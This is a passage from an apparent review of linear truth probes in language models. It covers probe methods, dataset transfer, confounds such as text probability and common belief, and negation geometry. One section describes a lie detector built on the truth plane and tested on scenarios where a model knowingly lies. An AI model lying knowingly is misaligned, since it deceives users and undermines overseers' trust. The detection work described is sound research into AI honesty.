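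This favors θ as the estimate of how a model encodes truth, but θ is an imperfect match. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference had a large component that neither separated the classes nor changed behavior. Logistic directions can also work well. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the developer, the average of four logistic directions raised compliance from 13% to 53%. Fisher's discriminant, which separated the same cases best, raised it only to 16%. They did not try the plain mean difference.

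### Why researchers center the data

The mass-mean formula has no cutoff term, so it labels a statement true whenever θ · x is positive. This makes sense only if zero lies midway between the true and false means. Researchers therefore subtract the dataset's average activation first, which puts zero at the midpoint if half the statements are true.

They repeat this for each new dataset, using that dataset's own average. Statements about cities and statements about Spanish words differ in many ways besides truth, and these differences shift all of a dataset's activations together. If the shift has a component along θ, a cutoff chosen on the city statements could label every Spanish statement true, even if θ ranks every true Spanish statement above every false one.

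Centering removes the shift, but it requires a batch of statements from the new dataset, about half of them true. Suppose the true and false means lie at 1 and −1 along θ and 90% of the batch is true. The batch average, which becomes the cutoff, is then 0.8, so a typical true statement is only 0.2 above it, compared with 1 in a balanced batch. Successful transfer with centered data is therefore evidence of a shared direction but not of a shared cutoff, and someone with a single statement on a new subject would not know where to put the cutoff. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier likewise needed a new cutoff for sentences that the model wrote. AUROC hides this problem because it is calculated without choosing a cutoff.

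### Which token and which layer

To decide where to read the activations, Marks and Tegmark used patching, copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved the activations. Then they replaced "Toronto" with "Chicago" and reran the model many times, each time swapping in one saved activation. The further a swap moved the verdict toward TRUE, the more that activation mattered.

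Activations mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer was already readable. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the end of the statement holds information about the whole statement. They read activations at the full stop because those at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China" together. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, also read activations at the final punctuation mark, and subtract a separate average for each kind of token so that a question mark is not mistaken for a grammatical difference. The full stop is not always the right place to read, since patching it in LLaMA-2-70B had a clear effect for city statements but not for Spanish translations.

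Sadeghi and Becker found that taking the highest score among all of an answer's tokens, instead of using the last token, lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.05 to 0.10. Averaging the activations lowered it by about 0.01.

Some groups choose the layer by patching, and others pick the one with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which is Fisher's criterion. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them. Accuracy on the training dataset is also a poor guide, because their probe for city statements was already nearly perfect in early layers where it ranked false negated statements above true ones. For simple facts, the directions changed sharply in the middle layers and resembled each other more after that. For arithmetic, truth became readable in much later layers.

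The best layer for reading truth may also be a poor one for changing the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 28, close to the peak of 0.96 at layer 14. Adding θ raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one by 0.46 at layer 10, but by only 0.01 at layer 28. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that adding a mean-difference direction for "correct" worked in the middle layers but, for one answer format, had the opposite effect nine-tenths of the way through the model.

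## Transfer between datasets of simple statements

A probe can fail on a new subject because the model doesn't know the facts or the statements are ambiguous, even if the probe's direction is not at fault. Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid both problems by using easy facts and fixed sentence templates. Each of their own datasets has one subject and one sentence form, and both change from one dataset to the next. This makes their data well suited to testing whether datasets share a truth direction.

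### The datasets

Marks and Tegmark built eight datasets and adapted three from earlier work. For negated cities, "smaller than" and the two joined forms, the examples are statements from the other datasets rewritten using the templates.

| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) |
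| Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) |
| Negated translations | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. (true) |
| Conjunctions | 1,500 | It is the case both that Sevastopol is in Ukraine and that Baghdad is in China. (false) |
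| Disjunctions | 1,500 | It is the case either that Sevastopol is in Ukraine or that Baghdad is in China. (true) |
| Companies | 1,200 | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) |
| Common claims | 4,450 | Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous. (false) |
| CounterFact | 31,960 | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) |

The cities all have more than 500,000 people and a name that no other city on the list shares. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with several good English equivalents. The number datasets use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, whose 45 × 44 ordered pairs give 1,980 statements. LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much bigger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty. Marks and Tegmark kept the range narrow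 because size would have dominated their plots if they had included small numbers.

The last three datasets are messier. The statements about companies come from Azaria and Mitchell. GPT-3, an older language model, wrote the common claims, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which all the human labellers agreed, but one statement labelled true is still "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." CounterFact pairs each of its facts about people, places and things with a false version.

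### Plots of principal components

Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for the structure by eye. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most (the first principal component), then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it (the second), and so on. Plotting each statement by its position along the first two components reduces thousands of numbers to two. The method doesn't use the truth labels, so if true and false statements still form separate clusters, truth, or something correlated with it, must account for much of the variation.

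Whether the first principal component lies close to the truth direction depends on what else varies in the data. In the earlier worked example, truth lay along the horizontal axis, and an unrelated feature varied along (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 2. The first principal component of those data is 46 degrees from the truth axis and 7 degrees from the unrelated feature. Reducing the feature's standard deviation to 0.5 brings the component within 7 degrees of the truth axis. A fixed template also brings the component closer to the truth direction in real activations, because little besides truth varies between the statements.

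The models received each statement alone, without being asked whether it was true. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the true and false statements in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built separated clearly along the first two principal components. They then computed the first component from statements about cities and countries in LLaMA-2-13B, without using labels, and plotted other datasets along it. This direction also separated true from false number comparisons, Spanish translations, common claims and CounterFact statements.

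The alignment had exceptions. In the same model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so the true statements of one dataset lay on the side of the false statements of the other. The two datasets aligned in LLaMA-2-70B. In one middle layer of the smaller model, the directions separating true from false statements were roughly perpendicular for city statements and their negations, but they aligned in later layers.

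### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements alone, city statements with their negations, "larger than" statements alone, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements. They used logistic regression, mass-mean probes and, for the two training sets that contain opposites, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. They trained each probe on a random 80% of its training set and tested it on all eleven datasets, using the remaining 20% to test it on the training set itself.

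Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on the Spanish translations in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, for all three methods. They did so even though the training sentences contain only numbers and the words that compare them, and the test sentences contain no numbers. CCS did as well as the other two methods without using labels that mark the number comparisons as true or false.

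Other transfers were much weaker. The table compares the accuracy Garg lists for the mass-mean probes on four of them with the accuracy of Garg's classifier that uses only the wording of the statements.

| Trained on | Tested on | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
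| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

In both weak cases, the probe was trained on one half of a pair of opposites and tested on the other half. In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe trained on "larger than" statements gets 93% of "smaller than" statements wrong, although the numbers are the same and only one word differs. Difference in subject matter is evidently not the main obstacle, since a probe trained on statements about numbers can classify statements about Spanish vocabulary with 97% accuracy.

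*MURANO* reproduced the original results reasonably well. It retrained logistic and mass-mean probes for LLaMA-2-13B on two of the training sets and tested them on six datasets. Across the 24 accuracies, the largest difference from the original results was 10.5 percentage points. This is close enough to confirm the pattern, but it means that a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

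*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes across logical transformations, subjects and sentence forms. It reported a high degree of generalization, but also found that some models have no consistent truth direction. A LessWrong forum post, *how well do truth probes generalise*, found that probes trained on conjunctions of city statements generalized surprisingly well. One commenter, who had run similar tests on LLaMA-2-13B, suggested that conjunctions may help a probe find truth in general rather than just correct recall of a fact. In the commenter's experience, probes for that model transferred better between datasets that test recall, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and number comparisons.

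*Social Priors* (2026) offers some further evidence from a newer model, Qwen3-32B. It fitted a single direction on 354 statements each from the cities, the translations and the negations of both, then applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. On 200 held-out statements, the direction's AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. With a cutoff that passed only 1% of false statements, however, it correctly classified just half of the true ones in the median model. The test mainly shows that the direction still works after further training, not that it transfers to a new subject.

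*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing probes give neither accurate labels nor reliable confidence estimates when judged against the model's own knowledge. It also disputes the assumption that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single direction, and argues that a probe should account for statements that are neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark's datasets contain only true and false statements, so successful transfer between them doesn't show how a probe would handle statements that are neither.

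### Why training on opposites helps

Adding the opposite of each statement to the training data improved transfer. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because a model can represent another feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For number comparisons, an obvious candidate for this feature is whether the first number is larger.

Suppose an activation, after centering, contains +T if the statement is true and −T if it is false. Suppose it also contains +B if the first number is bigger and −B if it is smaller, where T and B are vectors. "Ninety is larger than fifty" would be true with the bigger number first, while "Fifty is smaller than ninety" would be true with the smaller number first. Then

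"larger than": true statements are at T + B, false ones at −T − B

"smaller than": true statements are at T − B, false ones at −T + B

A mass-mean probe trained only on "larger than" learns the direction θ = 2(T + B). Its score for a true "smaller than" statement is

θ · (T − B) = 2(T + B) · (T − B) = 2(|T|² − |B|²)

The probe transfers if the model represents truth more strongly than the order of the numbers, meaning that the truth vector is longer than the order vector. If the order vector is longer, the probe mislabels nearly every statement, as it did in LLaMA-2-13B. If the two were about equally long, one would expect an accuracy like the 0.55 in LLaMA-2-70B.

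When the probe is trained on both datasets together, half of the true statements contain +B and half contain −B, so B cancels from their average. B also cancels from the average of the false statements, so the probe learns θ = 2T. Adding more "larger than" statements could not remove B, because B and T always occur together in those statements.

For cities, Marks and Tegmark propose "close association" as the other feature. Beijing and China are closely associated whether the sentence says Beijing is in China or says it isn't, so association is positively correlated with truth in the plain statements and negatively correlated with it in the negated ones.

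The number comparisons support this explanation more strongly than the cities and their negations do. When Marks and Tegmark added negated cities to the training data, most of the gain came from better scores on the negated translations, so the probe may just have learned to handle the word "not". Adding "smaller than" statements improved accuracy on datasets that resemble neither kind of number comparison. The explanation does not cover why mass-mean probes in LLaMA-2-70B performed poorly on average when trained on cities and their negations, but well when trained on number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark report that they do not know the reason.

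Using opposite statements cancels only the features whose correlation with truth reverses between the two datasets. A feature that correlates with truth in the same way in both will remain in θ, and its effect on a test set will be hard to distinguish from that of truth. Three such features could explain the successful transfers even if the model does not represent truth: how probable the text is, how it is worded, and how many people believe the statement.

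### Likely wording

Language models learn by estimating how probable text is, so their activations must contain information about probability. If true sentences are more probable than false ones, a direction that represents probability would transfer between datasets and look like a truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark's correlations between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B show how well a direction that tracked only text probability would separate true statements from false ones. We can convert each correlation into the accuracy of a classifier that labels the more probable half of the statements true. The conversion assumes that the log probabilities of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width.

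| Dataset | Correlation of truth with text probability | Accuracy from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Cities | 0.85 | about 95% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | about 21% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | about 3% |

As the first row shows, the best-known transfer result could reflect the probability of the text rather than its truth. Probes trained on numbers labeled the Spanish translations with 97% accuracy, but a probe that used only text probability could do at least as well. The same objection applies to any transfer between the city and translation datasets without negations.

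The results on negated translations rule out the explanation that the probe detects probable text. A probe that did so would misclassify almost all of these statements, but in LLaMA-2-70B the probe trained on statements about cities and their negations classified 99% of them correctly. It could learn to separate truth from probability because the two are positively correlated in one half of its training data and negatively correlated in the other.

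As a second check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that is likely or unlikely but states no facts. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens from scratch, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. One passage, from a question about programming, ends "I have installed python 3.7 together", where the last word is the unlikely one. Probes trained to tell the two kinds of ending apart were accurate on some of the factual datasets, such as the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially those in which probable statements tend to be false. (Adding the mass-mean direction from this dataset to the activations nevertheless changed the model's verdicts more than its poor accuracy would suggest.)

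This control is less strict than the correlations. It varies only the final token of a rambling passage, and a model might represent an odd final token differently from an improbable claim, which could explain the failure to transfer. The control does at least show that a direction found from likely text is a poor substitute for one found from true statements.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, reused the likely-text dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained mass-mean probes on one layer's activations and, separately, on its centroids, which summarize how the layer's output would respond to small changes in its input. The centroid probes transferred better to the factual datasets. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that centroids capture the production of a truthful statement. But on datasets where true statements are also the more probable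 text, a better detector of probable text would also score higher, so an improvement there could come from detecting either truth or probability.

### Surface wording

A simpler possibility is that the probes pick up particular words or letters. Garg (October 2026) tested this with classifiers that use only the wording of a statement. The inputs are counts of single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, with common ones given less weight. Garg trained linear and nonlinear versions, chose between them using held-out training statements, and tested the chosen version once.

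Within a single dataset, these classifiers scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on nine of the eleven sets. The highest of these scores was for the Spanish translations, where the small test set leaves a wide margin of error, from 0.52 to 0.76. The classifiers could reliably tell true statements from false ones only in the number comparisons. Probes trained on those comparisons could have relied on the number words, but they still learned something that worked on Spanish vocabulary.

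Garg also expresses each result as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieved:

(probe accuracy − wording accuracy) / (1 − wording accuracy)

This is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 for the transfer from numbers to Spanish, and 0.98 for the transfer from cities and their negations to the negated translations.

The formula doesn't apply to the two weak transfers, where the wording classifier scored far below chance. It scored 0.00 when "larger" became "smaller", because a classifier that has learned to call sentences beginning with "Ninety-eight" true is then wrong about every such sentence. On the negated cities, the chosen classifier scored 0.35 because it had memorized some pairs of city and country, and the negated dataset repeats each pair with the opposite label. A linear version memorized less and stayed near chance, at 0.47. The probe for LLaMA-2-70B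 scored 0.37, about the same as the memorizing classifier, so its score offers no evidence of a truth direction. The probe for LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.75, far better than the wording alone would predict.

The probes' scores of 0.94 and 0.98 are limited evidence for a truth direction, because the wording classifier they are compared with was bound to score about 0.5. It was trained on number comparisons, which contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, such as that "silla" means "chair". The probes' higher scores show that they use information from the model beyond the surface of the text. That information could still be which words tend to occur together, and the negated statements are needed to rule this out.

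### Common belief

Common belief is the hardest of the three to exclude. Almost all the statements in Marks and Tegmark's own datasets are either true and generally believed or false and generally rejected. A probe for common belief will therefore transfer about as well as a probe for truth, however many subjects the tests cover.

Training on statements and their opposites cannot separate truth from belief. It works when a feature's relation to truth reverses, but negating a statement doesn't reverse belief's relation to truth, so anyone who rejects "Baghdad is in China" accepts "Baghdad is not in China". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the same goes for "uncontroversial", "verifiable" and "believed by educated people". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the general worry that a probe may find a sentence's truth as judged from some perspective other than the model's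 own.

Distinguishing a probe for truth from a probe for common belief requires data from the two missing groups, popular misconceptions and true statements that most people would reject. A probe for common belief should label the misconceptions true, while a probe for truth should label them false. This test works only if the model has learned the correct answers. If it has learned a misconception as fact, either kind of probe could label it true.

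*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained truth probes by Marks and Tegmark's method, then trained a second probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims that they did not. The second probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is evidence against the rival explanation, because the two directions should have overlapped if the truth probe mostly measured whether people believe a claim.

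This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could represent "people used to believe this" separately from "people believe this now", and only the second would be an alternative to truth as an explanation for the results on the city statements. The paper also cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, and that a probe trained on plain facts may measure something different on plausible falsehoods.

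Researchers label misconceptions false because experts reject them, so even a good set of misconceptions could not show whether the direction represents truth or acceptance by experts. Distinguishing the two would require statements nobody had an opinion on when the model was trained, such as the result of a long calculation no one had yet done, or a later measurement whose result the model could have worked out from what it knew.

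## Negated statements: one direction or two

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to show that their probes detect more than how probable a text is. But truth probes had done poorly in earlier tests with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested it on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." After training only on affirmative statements, the classifier was wrong more often than right in five of six tests.

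### Classifiers that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann read activations at the last word of each statement, in layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60 layers. For each test they trained ten classifiers and reported the most accurate, which slightly inflates the results. They trained on Azaria and Mitchell's topics and another 10,000 statements about capital cities, leaving out the topic they would test. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. In a second round they trained on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations they would test, and on the negated statements from the other topic.

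| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | none | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts | companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | none | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | none | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies | facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, rather than a representation of truth itself. The classifiers' 37% accuracy on negated statements suggests a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears, such as whether the things named in the sentence are associated with each other. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's candidates, "true and contains no negation", doesn't fit this result as well, because a classifier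 for that feature would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, failed in another way. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of statements and their negations, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy both penalties in its training loss.

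*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure to generalize to negated statements to the model rather than the probe. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in LLaMA-2-7B, succeeded on four in LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of these results may be only slightly better than chance. Size alone also does not explain why LLaMA-30B did so badly, since it is more than twice the size of LLaMA-2-13B.

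### A plane with two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to the arrangement of the activations. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, and that the plane contains two directions of interest. One separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other separates them too, but with its ends swapped for negated statements. An activation a is then roughly

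a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is an average activation, t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-dependent one. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Four sentences about Paris cover all the combinations of τ and p.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
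| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 when the sentence mentions France and −1 when it mentions Japan, so for simple facts, t_P could just be the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed rather than a separate notion of truth for each polarity.

Setting p to 1 puts true affirmative statements at μ + (t_G + t_P) and false ones at μ − (t_G + t_P), so they separate along t_G + t_P. Setting p to −1 shows that negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

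(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, both directions have squared length |t_G|² + |t_P|², and the cosine between them is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

The result depends on which of the two vectors is longer, as it does for truth and the order of the numbers in "larger than" statements. The table gives the scores of true statements along t_G + t_P, the direction that a mass-mean probe learns from affirmative statements, with |t_G|² set to 1. False statements have the same scores with the opposite sign.

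| Squared length of t_P | Cosine | True affirmative | True negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | −0.58 | 4.8 | −2.8 | reversed |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | chance |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.8 | transfer |

Unless the noise is large, the probe ranks nearly every pair of true and false negated statements backwards, because the true ones score −2.8 and the false ones 2.8. This happens even though the two directions are about 126 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.58) rather than fully opposite.

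In all three cases, t_G alone separates every true statement from every false one. A shared direction can therefore exist even where a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails completely, and training on statements together with their opposites again fixes the failure.

However, the effect of adding negated statements depends on their share of the training data. If that share is q, the mean-difference direction is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 3% and the coefficient of t_P would still be 0.93. The formula does not apply exactly to their classifier, which was a small neural network, but the classifier could still have misclassified the negated statements with little loss of training accuracy. Their second round of tests is therefore weaker evidence against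 a shared direction than it seems.

### A detector built on the plane

Bürger and colleagues used the plane to build a detector for false statements and for lies, which they define as false statements a model produces knowingly.

1. Run labelled statements through the model, half of them affirmative and half negated, and record the activation at the full stop.

2. Find the values of μ, t_G and t_P that bring the formula closest to the recorded activations.

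3. Train a linear classifier to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weights give a polarity direction, which marks the presence of "not" and, unlike t_P, has nothing to do with truth.

4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its positions along t_G and along the polarity direction, and fit a logistic regression to them. The polarity direction is there because the best cutoff along t_G can differ between affirmative and negated statements.

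The detector labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 scenarios in which the model writes a reply, sometimes a lie, after some introductory text. In one version of this comparison, the detector was 95% accurate (±2 points), logistic regression 79% (±8) and CCS 73% (±12). The final paper reports 94% for the scenarios as well. An earlier abstract gave 82%, so the figure seems sensitive to details of the method or the test.

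The scenarios differ from the training data far more than sets of short factual sentences differ from each other, so success on them is good evidence that t_G does more than handle negation. With only 52 scenarios, though, the size of the advantage over logistic regression is uncertain.

### From association to truth across layers

The three cases in the table also occur one after another across the layers of a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements and the direction separating their true from false negations are opposite in early layers, perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned later.

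Poulis and colleagues (April 2026) measured the change in Llama-3.1-8B by computing the fraction of truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. A direction's share is proportional to its squared length, so the ratio of 3.8 corresponds to the first row of the table. Layer 7 is indeed one of the layers where their probe for city statements ranked the negated ones backwards. At layer 12 each direction explained about 0.33, as in the second row. After that, t_P's share fell and t_G's became the larger, and the probe transferred to negated statements.

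Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. A natural reading is that the model first represents whether Paris and France go together and only later combines this with "not" to get the truth value of the whole sentence. This reading is inferred from the order in which the directions appear, since Poulis and colleagues did not trace the computation itself.

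Negation may be one instance of a wider pattern. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions for statements with and without context in four models. These directions were also roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle layers.

The layer-by-layer account is convincing for the models in which researchers have measured it, but it leaves some failures unexplained. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of 60, where t_G should already dominate. They read the last word instead of the full stop, but they had found in initial tests that this made little difference. A model's last layers also prepare its prediction of the next word, which may displace other information. The result for LLaMA-2-70B is also hard to explain, because Marks and Tegmark's probe for city statements got only 37% of the negated ones right.

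The timing also varies between models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the reversed stage at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which by the formula makes the squared length of t_P about 2.4 times that of t_G. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. t_G reached 0.954 on the same negated statements, tested on facts that were not used to compute it.

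### Is the general direction a single feature?

The two-direction model is partly true by arithmetic. Let t_A be the mean of true affirmative statements minus the mean of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Then t_G is proportional to t_A + t_N and t_P to t_A − t_N. The sum and difference of any two vectors that do not lie on one line span a plane. Even if a model had two unrelated truth directions, one for each polarity, their sum would separate true from false statements of both kinds. At layer 12, where t_A and t_N are perpendicular, two unrelated directions fit the geometry as well as a general direction does. The better evidence for t_G is that it generalizes to new topics and to lies in scenarios, and that it persists in later layers while t_P fades.

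In a public exchange about the paper, Kretschmar asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture. One of his examples was a feature for "true or French, but not both". This feature is present only in true English statements and false French ones, so in English text it would become part of t_G unnoticed. If t_F is the vector for this feature and t_C is the rest of t_G, English statements separate along t_C + t_F and French ones along t_C − t_F, just as affirmative and negated statements separate along t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. A probe trained on English would then fail on French whenever t_F was longer than t_C.

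The researchers replied that they could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the text. They pointed out that t_G had still worked on new topics, new sentence forms, the scenarios, and statements that ended in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. They also doubted that elementary features exist. Each new kind of text on which t_G works rules out some possible mixtures, but none can rule out all of them.

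Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for additional directions by changing models' answers. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors. Adding a vector to the activations should turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing the activations' component along it should turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and neither change should affect unrelated text much. The weighted sums of these vectors with no negative weights form a cone. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random weighted sums from each cone and measured the percentage of answers that switched.

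| Model | 1 vector | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models thus have at least five perpendicular directions that control their answers, but this does not show that they represent truth in five dimensions. If a model's verdict depended only on the position along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), a large enough push along any of the five coordinate axes would change the verdict, because each axis is about 63 degrees from that vector. The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain this way, because deleting one axis leaves four-fifths of the vector's squared length. However, a direction that merely favored "Yes" over "No" would achieve the first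 two aims without representing truth. For every model in the table, a single vector was enough to switch nearly all the answers.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also finds about two dimensions, using a different method. It trained probes on 16 models, with one direction for "true" and another for "false". If these were exact opposites, they would span one dimension. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, was 1.73 with one kind of probe and 1.93 with the other. But the probes also had to recognize statements that are neither true nor false, which can keep the two directions from being opposites even when true and false statements lie on a single line. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the others at (0, 1), the direction to "true" from the average of the other two groups is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding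 direction to "false" is (−1.5, −0.5).

Vicidomini directly measures how much of the truth signal in small models lies along one axis. The axis is the direction along which paired true and false statements differ most. All the pairs are affirmative, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The table compares the AUROC of this axis with that of a logistic regression probe at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

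| Statements | Pairs | Axis | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts that the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini attributes the gap to the number of dimensions truth occupies, and argues that this number is one when the model knows the facts and more than one when it does not. (The model could complete only 32% of a sample of the CounterFact facts.) But a logistic regression probe also scores each statement along a single direction, so the gap is between two ways of choosing one direction and does not show that a second is needed. The probe may do better simply because its direction tilts away from unrelated variation, as in Fisher's discriminant. When Vicidomini gave a classifier the two most prominent directions, its AUROC on the common facts was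 0.931, no better than with one.

The link between the gap and knowledge is also weak. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap narrows as the share of known facts rises, but the results for 14 models do not consistently show this. Between the two Granite models, the gap rises from 0.144 to 0.150 while the share goes from 26% to 34%. Of the two Gemma models, the one with the slightly lower share has a much smaller gap, 0.007 compared with 0.098.

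The jump to 0.203 on the mixed statements is more informative, because it suggests that different kinds of facts have somewhat different truth directions. Vicidomini then fitted a separate axis to each category of fact and compared the angles between the axes in one model with those in another. The angles agreed to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement error. A direction fitted to a mixture of categories is then a compromise between axes that differ in a consistent way, and it fits some of them better than others.

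## Transfer across tasks and kinds of truth

Most of the statements so far are short factual sentences. A direction that separates the true ones from the false ones might not work on a summary of a news article or the ending of a story. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested a much wider range of text. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary perpendicular to a truth direction.)

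The first probes for LLaMA-2-7b-chat were trained on a single dataset, TruthfulQA. Logistic regression reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The mass-mean probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 63% both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets, so it was more accurate than either probe outside TruthfulQA.

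### Training on many tasks

Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 tasks. Each dataset pairs a piece of text with correct and incorrect responses. For multiple-choice questions, the incorrect response is one of the wrong options. For most other datasets, GPT-4 wrote a convincing false answer. The researchers trained on 14 tasks (41 datasets) and tested on the other three: trivia and science questions, summarization, and sentence completion.

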